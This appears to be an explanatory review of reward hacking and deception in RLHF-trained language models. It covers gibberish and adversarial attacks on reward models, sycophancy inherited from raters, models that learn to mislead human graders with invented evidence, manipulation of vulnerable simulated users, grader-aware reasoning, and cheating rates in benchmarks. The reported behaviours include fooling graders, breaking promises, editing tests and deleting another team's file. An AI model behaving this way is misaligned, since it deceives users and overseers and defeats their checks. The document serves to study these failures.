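Attacks on one model rarely worked on another. When Llama 405B replaced people as the judge, it confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool judge models too.

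They then added about 1,000 of these failures to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. But in the simulated setting, the best policy was only slightly better, so the main benefit was that policies declined later and more gradually.

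The improvement barely showed on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, where the new reward model scored 84.0% and the old one 83.3%. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF, and adding more than about 1,000 examples made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. Because Adv-RM relies on one reward model to expose another's mistakes, it also misses any text that both overrate.

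### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Adv-RM's attacker still writes text close to ordinary language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, removed that restriction. They put a fixed scrambling step between the attacking model and the reward model, which turned everything the attacker wrote into nonsense. They then used reinforcement learning to train the attacker to write text whose scrambled version scored well. The method needs only the reward model's scores, not its parameters or a second model for comparison.

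The attacks targeted two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The version built on Llama ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer accuracy test. One scrambling method decoded the attacker's token numbers with a different model's vocabulary, and the other shuffled a shared vocabulary. The table shows average scores on 100 prompts and, in brackets, the share of gibberish answers that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

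| Text scored | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 (0%) | −7.9 (1%) |
| Gibberish, different vocabulary | 33.6 (97.6%) | 16.9 (97.9%) |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 (100%) | 14.8 (92.9%) |

Random tokens score low, so these reward models don't simply reward all nonsense. Before training, the shuffled text averaged −18.2 on the Llama-based model, and only about 1% of it outscored GPT-5. Training found the rare patterns that score well, some of which work only at full length. In one test, answers cut to 1,792 tokens averaged about 7, while the complete 2,048-token answers averaged above 30.

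A policy in ordinary training would almost never write such strings, and the attack had no KL penalty to constrain it. The experiment shows that these strings exist and that a search guided only by scores can find them, but it doesn't show that normal RLHF would. More readable exploits can also transfer from one type of overseer to another. Li and colleagues found strings using a small yes-or-no judge, then tested them on a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The strings raised the share of bad answers that the model scored at least 4 out of 5 from 38% to 81%.

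### Flaws that come from the raters

A human reader would reject the gibberish at once. Other overrated text appeals to the reward model because similar text appealed to the people who rated it. If S is the reward model's score, H the human reward and T the true reward, all on the same scale, the total error splits into two parts:

$$S - T = (S - H) + (H - T)$$

The gap S − H contains *machine-only flaws*, where the reward model's score differs from its raters' judgments. The gap H − T contains the raters' own mistakes, which a reward model that predicts raters well will reproduce as *inherited flaws*. Gao and colleagues draw the same distinction and say that their experiment covers only the first gap, because the gold model replaced the raters. As an example of the second, they cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

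Reward models often share some biases with people but not others. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more full of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. They compared the choices of four reward models with majority votes from people. The reward models mostly agreed with people about lists, but they chose jargon and vague answers much more often than people did.

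In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters preferred the answer with jargon 54% of the time. The reward models seem to have turned this slight preference into a strong one. A policy trained on their scores might start by adding a little jargon that people like, then add enough to annoy them.

The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but the two disagreed on about 41% of individual pairs. Further training to discourage the bias raised the disagreement to 44%. Bharadwaj and colleagues count this as worse calibration because they treat the human majority as the standard. But where raters favor flattery too much, a correct reward model would differ from them.

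Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a preference for agreement passes from raters to a policy. *Sycophancy* here means endorsing a user's false belief. Let *p* be the share of the original policy's answers that do this, and let *b* be the strength of optimisation. When *b* is small, the share changes by about

$$b \, p(1-p) \times (\text{mean reward for agreeing} - \text{mean reward for correcting})$$

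Training increases sycophancy if the original policy sometimes agrees with the mistake and raters favour agreement strongly enough to make the reward gap positive. If the policy never agrees, training has no sycophancy to amplify. The analysis assumes unlimited preference data, so collecting more of the same ratings wouldn't remove the bias.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts in which a user suggests something false. On about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't establish that raters caused these reward models to favour agreement, but the researchers cite earlier evidence that people tend to prefer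 answers that match the user's beliefs even when other qualities are equal.

They think their analysis supports using non-human feedback, such as explicit rules or oversight by models. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results give some reason for caution about oversight by models. As judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

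Inherited flaws are close to what Christiano feared when he imagined a classifier that had learned people can be bribed. They are also the flaws that a policy can exploit in both the reward model and people. Gibberish raises S but lowers H, so readers will notice it more easily the more a policy relies on it. Flattery raises S because raters rewarded it, so a policy that pursues S can also raise H without any information about the people who will read its answers. A quirk that the reward model didn't inherit might also happen to fool people, but the score doesn't favour such quirks over ones that people would reject.

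Reading a sample of high-scoring answers will quickly expose gibberish, but readers who share the raters' weaknesses will approve of the flattering answers. Comparing reward models, as Adv-RM does, has a similar problem if they were all trained on ratings from people with the same tastes. Finding a flaw inherited from raters requires an independent way to check what is true, such as an answer key. Wen and colleagues had one when they tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to human raters.

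## Wrong answers that win human approval

Wen and colleagues paid people to judge the work models did on two tasks before and after RLHF. The researchers never told the models to mislead anyone or trained them on misleading examples. After RLHF, the models were right about as often as before, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers. Other researchers later examined the code and found faults serious enough to change what we can conclude from the experiment.

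### Three minutes for a long story

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most popular wrong one, then argue for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

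Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on earlier arguments of this kind, and a general one trained on about 39,000 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The programming task had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers studied how people checked code. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule matched the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters matched each other.

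The 35 people who judged the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 and dropped those who did badly in a trial, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. Each rater saw the question, both options, the model's argument and the full passage. Reading the passage at an ordinary speed would take about 15 minutes, but raters had three, so they could only search it for the relevant parts. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

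Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one. For a verdict on a program, they earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether it was right and how confident they were. They rated their confidence that the answer was correct on a five-step scale, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and no rater judged the same question twice.

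### More approval without more right answers

The table shows how the raters' verdicts changed after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

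Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, raters' accuracy after training was worse than chance.

According to the paper's abstract, the false positive rate "increases by 24.1%" on reading and by 18.3% on programming. Both figures are percentage points, and the relative increases are 59% and 62%.

Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise. Their sampling method implies about 100 such questions in each setting, which gives each increase a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The increases are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain.

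The raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten raters and the increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

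In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward and tested them on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. These models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On the reading task, their arguments often left raters unsure, because the reward depended only on the choice of answer and not on the quality of the argument. The comparison suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, made the wrong answers more convincing.

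### How the wrong answers got through

Wen and colleagues also read the raters' explanations of their verdicts. On the reading task, models invented evidence both before and after training. The earlier inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, but the later ones looked more authoritative. In one case the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and the rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support its answer.

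The model's arguments were also more consistent after training. Before, it sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained model defended the same option throughout, and false steps in its reasoning were harder to spot.

On programming tasks, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the earlier model's typically failed the first. One of the trained model's programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but every test its rater tried. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but the rater rejected it because its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. After training, wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, and were less likely to contain the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first.

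The programs unsurprisingly passed simple tests, because the reward directly favoured this. Wen and colleagues designed the reward to copy the raters' habits, so it shared their main weakness from the start. The tangled code is harder to explain, because nothing in the reward directly favoured it.

The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Similar probes had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On this model, the probe did little better than guessing.

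### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment. They reran the reading task with the general reward model and again found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They also noticed that the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. The model it started from already answered B 88.5% of the time. They went through the code to find out why.

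Neither reward model saw the story. Each received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it could judge how plausible the argument sounded but couldn't check it against the story or tell a real quotation from an invented one.

The policy also received little of each story, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 86% to 88% of cases. As a check on GPT-4o, they also had it answer the questions from the full stories, and it got 92% to 95% right.

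So for most questions, the policy could do little better than guess and argue well for its guess. Chandna and colleagues think this explains much of what Wen and colleagues observed.

They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in about 30% to 35% of cases and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the policy to write dense programs, which would partly explain the tangled code for reasons unrelated to the raters.

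### Repairing one of the three settings

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version of the reading task that used the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They had the policy reason before choosing an answer. They also wrote new prompts, based on an earlier study, with labels showing the judge whether each quotation appears in the story. Training now raised the policy's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

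Because they had changed several things at once, they ran a test (an *ablation*) to isolate the effect of the missing text. They shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement.

Chandna and colleagues say the ablation shows no reward hacking, because they count a run as reward hacking only if the true reward falls. The broader definition also includes runs that gain reward while accuracy stays near chance.

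The ablation also conflicts with their conclusion that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original training runs. When they removed the text again, accuracy did not fall as it had before. The new model or the new prompts must also have made some difference, but they didn't test those separately. The original fall was only about two percentage points, so it may not need much explaining.

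They did not repeat the human study. They argue that a model must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, so preventing the first should prevent the second. This is plausible but not certain, because a model can become more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong. If the repaired model's false positive rate had risen from 41% to 65%, as in the original experiment, accepted wrong answers would have fallen from 21% of all its answers (41% of the 51% that were wrong) to 18% (65% of 28%). Users would be somewhat better off overall, but the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch. Testing whether this happened would require human raters.

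They also did not repair the other two settings. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, since it also learned without the stories. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and they had a small academic budget.

### What the authors replied

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers said that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because real evaluators also have limited information and human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full stories either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other ways to check an argument. They also suspect that the restrictions on the reward models were bugs, because the original paper never mentions them.

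An appendix table in the paper offers a hint about the reward models: it lists what each one received, and the story is not included. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw part of it, so readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

The reply works better for the reward model than for the policy. An overseer that can't check everything is realistic, and this is what most worries people who study oversight. Even the human raters in this experiment had no time to read the passage. But shortening the policy's copy of the story prevents the policy from finding the right answer, rather than simulating weak oversight.

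But a policy can also be in that position simply because a problem is too hard for it. In the experiments in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, policies exploited their judges on hard problems and never on easy ones. Wen and colleagues made almost every question hard by shortening the stories, so their result is compatible with the repaired one. Training rewards convincing arguments when the policy can rarely be right and the overseer can't check, but it rewards correct answers when the policy can find them and the overseer has the evidence.

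The measurements of human judgement don't depend on why the model became persuasive. The raters had the passage, which the reward models lacked, yet they accepted more of the model's wrong answers after it was trained. So optimising against a poorly informed automatic overseer can produce text that also fools better-informed people. The experiment doesn't establish that ordinary RLHF does this, and its figures are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a well-built training run.

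Criticism has weakened the programming result less. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, and a reward based on too few tests is a realistic flaw. But the result still depends on ten raters, and the limit on program length may have caused the tangled code.

In both tasks the raters made mistakes while trying to grade well. Christiano described a more serious kind of attack, in which an answer changes what the rater is trying to do, but nothing in these raters' behaviour suggests that this happened.

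### When the users do the grading

Companies can also train models on feedback from their users. A user may click thumbs-up because they enjoyed reading an answer, without having checked it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, and their doubts concern training on paid raters' verdicts.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Extra safety training and filtering by a judge model helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

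Behaviour aimed at so few people is hard to notice. If manipulation raised approval among the vulnerable 2% from 50% to 100%, average approval would rise by only one percentage point. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose how many were vulnerable and to what, so the study can show what a policy learns when such users exist but not how common they are.

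In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

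Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company trusted the positive results from users over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

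OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The new reward signal may not have been the main cause of the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and it published no experiment that separated their effects. The user trial is clearer evidence that human approval was a bad guide to quality in this case, whatever caused the flattery, because users approved of a model that OpenAI withdrew within days.

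In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. People may like a flattering reply when they read it but think less of the model after a week of such replies. OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but it might not help with a model that people come to depend on, because they could remain satisfied for a long time.

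OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials looked good. It said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, but it did not say it would stop training on user feedback.

### How far a conversation can move people

We can't learn much about how persuadable people are in general from flattery or from arguments about short stories. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of these, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. The comparison group chatted about a neutral subject.

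The AI models moved people by about 14 points on average. Randomly chosen members of the public managed 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and prepared for about eight hours. After two more sessions of practice against the AI, they reached 9.7, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and reply length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, roughly one every 23 seconds. The total number of claims predicted how much people's opinions shifted better than the number of accurate claims did.

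People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. An overseer who judges an argument by how informative it seems is therefore vulnerable to false claims. Wen and colleagues' raters similarly reported finding invented evidence convincing.

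In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. A conversation with the AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser. When the researchers contacted people from the policy experiments again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

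Everyone in these experiments had agreed to discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot slips its arguments into ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single conversation that openly tried to change their minds.

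The single conversation raised support for the side argued in it by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion raised support by about 1 point, which is within the margin of error. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the effect of covert persuasion was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the single conversation's effect.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though Velez and colleagues had added features to the site that encouraged people to discuss the economy. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A typical covert attempt contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

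An experiment run before the eight-week campaign supports the idea that attention matters. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly instructed it to take a positive view of social media with some of them. This hidden bias moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income and five times that of the campaign. The effect was still detectable three weeks later.

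Even with the restrained campaign, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues also generated subtle and openly persuasive replies to the same messages and scored both with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The subtle replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on scores like these would somewhat discourage a policy from campaigning openly, at least when the user hadn't asked it to.

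### An opinion is not a grade

The persuasion studies measured people's opinions, so their results don't estimate how often a rater would accept a wrong answer. Hackenburg and colleagues measured movement on a scale of agreement, and Velez and colleagues measured the share of people who supported a policy. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, measured the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Someone who comes to support a basic income hasn't necessarily made a mistake, so a change of opinion isn't a false positive in the way that approving a broken program is.

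The persuaders also had instructions to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues even told their models to use a strategy that had worked best in earlier research. A policy in training has no such instructions, so it has to produce persuasive text by chance or work out that persuasion would help. The studies show how persuasive current models can be when asked, but not how much of that persuasion training would reinforce.

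In some ways a paid rater is harder to fool than someone chatting about politics, because the question has a right answer, the rater can search a passage or run a program, and accuracy earns more money. An employer can also mix in questions with known answers and dismiss people who do badly, as Wen and colleagues did before their main experiment. None of this helps much when a full check takes longer than the rater has. A policy can easily add five more claims to an argument, and the rater still has only three minutes to check everything.

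In other ways the rater is an easier target. The covert chatbot often had no chance to bring up its subject, but a rater has to read whatever the policy writes. A rater also has no stake in a story they have never read, whereas people often want to defend their political views. And the persuasion only has to last until the rater submits a verdict, rather than until an election, because the verdict goes into the training data even if the rater has second thoughts the next day.

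## Models that reason about their grader

In the experiments on exposure, a policy could exploit only strings it already produced by chance. A model that can reason about what its grader rewards depends less on chance. Training doesn't have to find each exploit separately, because it can reinforce the habit of thinking about the grader, which may earn rewards on many tasks.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes unfinished versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that reasoned about their grader. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, conducted the study together. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In another test, a model added irrelevant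 code to its program because a hidden grading script checked for it.

The researchers picked these examples by hand. Across the tests they designed to reveal such behaviour, two versions of the model wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs and took a final action aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would therefore miss some cases.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

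Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model used in training, the scoring system of a test or a monitor that watches the model in use. The model may value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. It may seek reward in some settings but not in others.

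Reward hacking doesn't require reward-seeking. The policies that learned to answer "{" didn't need a concept of a judge, and a coding model might mark difficult tests as "skip" purely out of learned habit. A reward-seeking model also won't necessarily hack its reward. If the grader is accurate, the best way to score well is to do the task properly, so the model behaves just like one that aims to do the task well.

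The two models behave differently only when the grader makes a mistake, when nobody is grading, or when the reward-seeker's prediction of what the grader rewards changes. Until then, the reward-seeker gets full reward, so nothing in training pushes it to change.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Giving a model a choice between its user and its grader doesn't reveal much. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the choice as a test and sided with the user. So they needed a way to change what a model believed about its grader without stating that belief in the prompt.

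Their solution was to train the model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy of the model learns from them that OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show a model acting on it, so there is no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then write code for the same tasks, and the measure is

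$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

R is the share of outputs with feature *f*, here list comprehensions. The brackets show what each copy of the model learned about the preferences of the grader (G) and the opposing party (D), where ¬*f* means a preference for loops. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the opposing party. It is zero if the model ignores both or gives them equal weight.

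The opposing party is there because early trials described only one party's preference at a time, and the models assumed that the other parties must agree with it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using list comprehensions.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the party the model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the model they had started from already did.

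### What changed as o3 trained

The researchers then tested four versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. They used three coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew between the earliest and latest versions, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises, where the model may have recalled the invented documents less often.

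A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a restricted tool to finish a task, but it could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

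| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned from the documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. The opposite belief made it honest, although it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. Results were similar in a test about falsifying regulatory reports. Good behaviour in an honesty test may therefore depend on the model believing that the grader rewards honesty.

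Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the tests. After this training, the grader gap for list comprehensions, averaged over three opposing parties, rose from 33 points to 86 for one model but only from 2 to 15 for the other. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

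All the evidence about change over time comes from a single training run of one model. Some of the implanted beliefs were also odd, such as the belief that OpenAI's executives have a policy on quotation marks. That might make the leadership's wishes easy to ignore, which would inflate the gap. But the researchers gave every version of o3 the same documents, so their oddity can't easily explain why the gap grew.

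### Awareness that stays unspoken

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, reports on *grader awareness*, meaning that a model represents that it will be graded. This is a weaker property than reward-seeking because a model can have it without acting on it. Anthropic studied grader awareness in coding tasks, using a version of the model that differed from the final one in important ways.

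The model almost never mentioned the grader in its text, so the researchers looked at its internal activity. They used a *natural language autoencoder*, which translates a model's activity at a given token into a short text description. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each transcript, and a Claude model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. Because these descriptions can be wrong, the researchers also compared the model's activity on sentences such as "The Assistant is writing code" with its activity on versions that mentioned grading. The difference gave them a second signal, which was stronger in the transcripts the first method had flagged.

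Most of the awareness was *nominal*, meaning the model only registered that a grader existed. Some was *exploitative*, meaning the model considered how the grader would interpret its actions. In one transcript, the model found a finished reference solution in the project's history and used it, and its written reasoning presented the choice as ordinary engineering. The tool described the same moment as reasoning that had to look like good practice rather than "matching the grader".

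Anthropic sorted its coding environments by the risk that a model would exploit a model-based grader. Nominal and exploitative awareness were both more common in the high-risk group, and exploitative awareness appeared almost only there. Both also increased over training in that group, with nominal awareness increasing more. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer transcripts.

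To test whether the awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed its internal signal while the model worked. The model then flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, and it less often advertised its own good conduct or announced that it was following instructions. Its reward from the graders also fell, although the content of its solutions stayed mostly the same. So the model had learned to add touches that its graders liked, much as policies learn to add length or flattery for a reward model, and part of this behaviour depended on an internal representation of the grader.

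Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real use inside the company. When the researchers made training prompts look more like real use, the three habits became rarer but awareness fell only modestly, so awareness can't be the only cause of the habits. Anthropic saw no reason in these results to worry about the model's alignment, but warned that too much grader awareness could affect how behaviour carries over from training to use.

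### How often current models cheat

Cheating that looks deliberate is now a familiar problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, cites a finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a cybersecurity benchmark's automatic scorer.

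The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
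| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With five runs of each scenario, Astra's rate amounts to about one run. The uncertainty is large (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far larger. Cheating here includes more than fooling a grader. For example, one agent, asked to free up disk space, deleted a file that another team was using.

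How often a model cheats depends heavily on the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five frontier models cheated in cybersecurity tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that when asked about it afterwards, they said the cheating was wrong less than half the time. The institute counted only cheating that an automated monitor caught, so it treats its rates as lower bounds.

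Other agents' work can also influence whether a model cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Reward-seeking can explain this, because the accepted cheat shows what the grader lets through. But most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", which a pure reward-seeker should have avoided, so some of the effect is probably imitation.

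Cheating in training may also have wider effects. Faisal reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 on models that learned to cheat in training and later showed more serious misalignment.

### Why a low rate is hard to read

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. If *a* is the share of runs in which it does so, then

$$\text{measured rate} = a \times c_{\text{aware}} + (1-a) \times c_{\text{unaware}}$$

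where the two *c* terms are how often it cheats when it does and doesn't recognise the test. Suppose the measured rate is 4%. If the model never recognises the test, it may cheat about 4% of the time on similar tasks in real use. If it recognises the test in nine runs out of ten and never cheats in those, it cheats 40% of the time when it suspects nothing. The measured rate alone can't tell these two models apart.

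peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a difference of this kind in November 2026. The test was a task built to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line to the prompt, which stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate went only from 57% to 53%. The post calls the result very tentative. It covers a single environment and a single change to the prompt, which the author had picked from an earlier post as the most telling.

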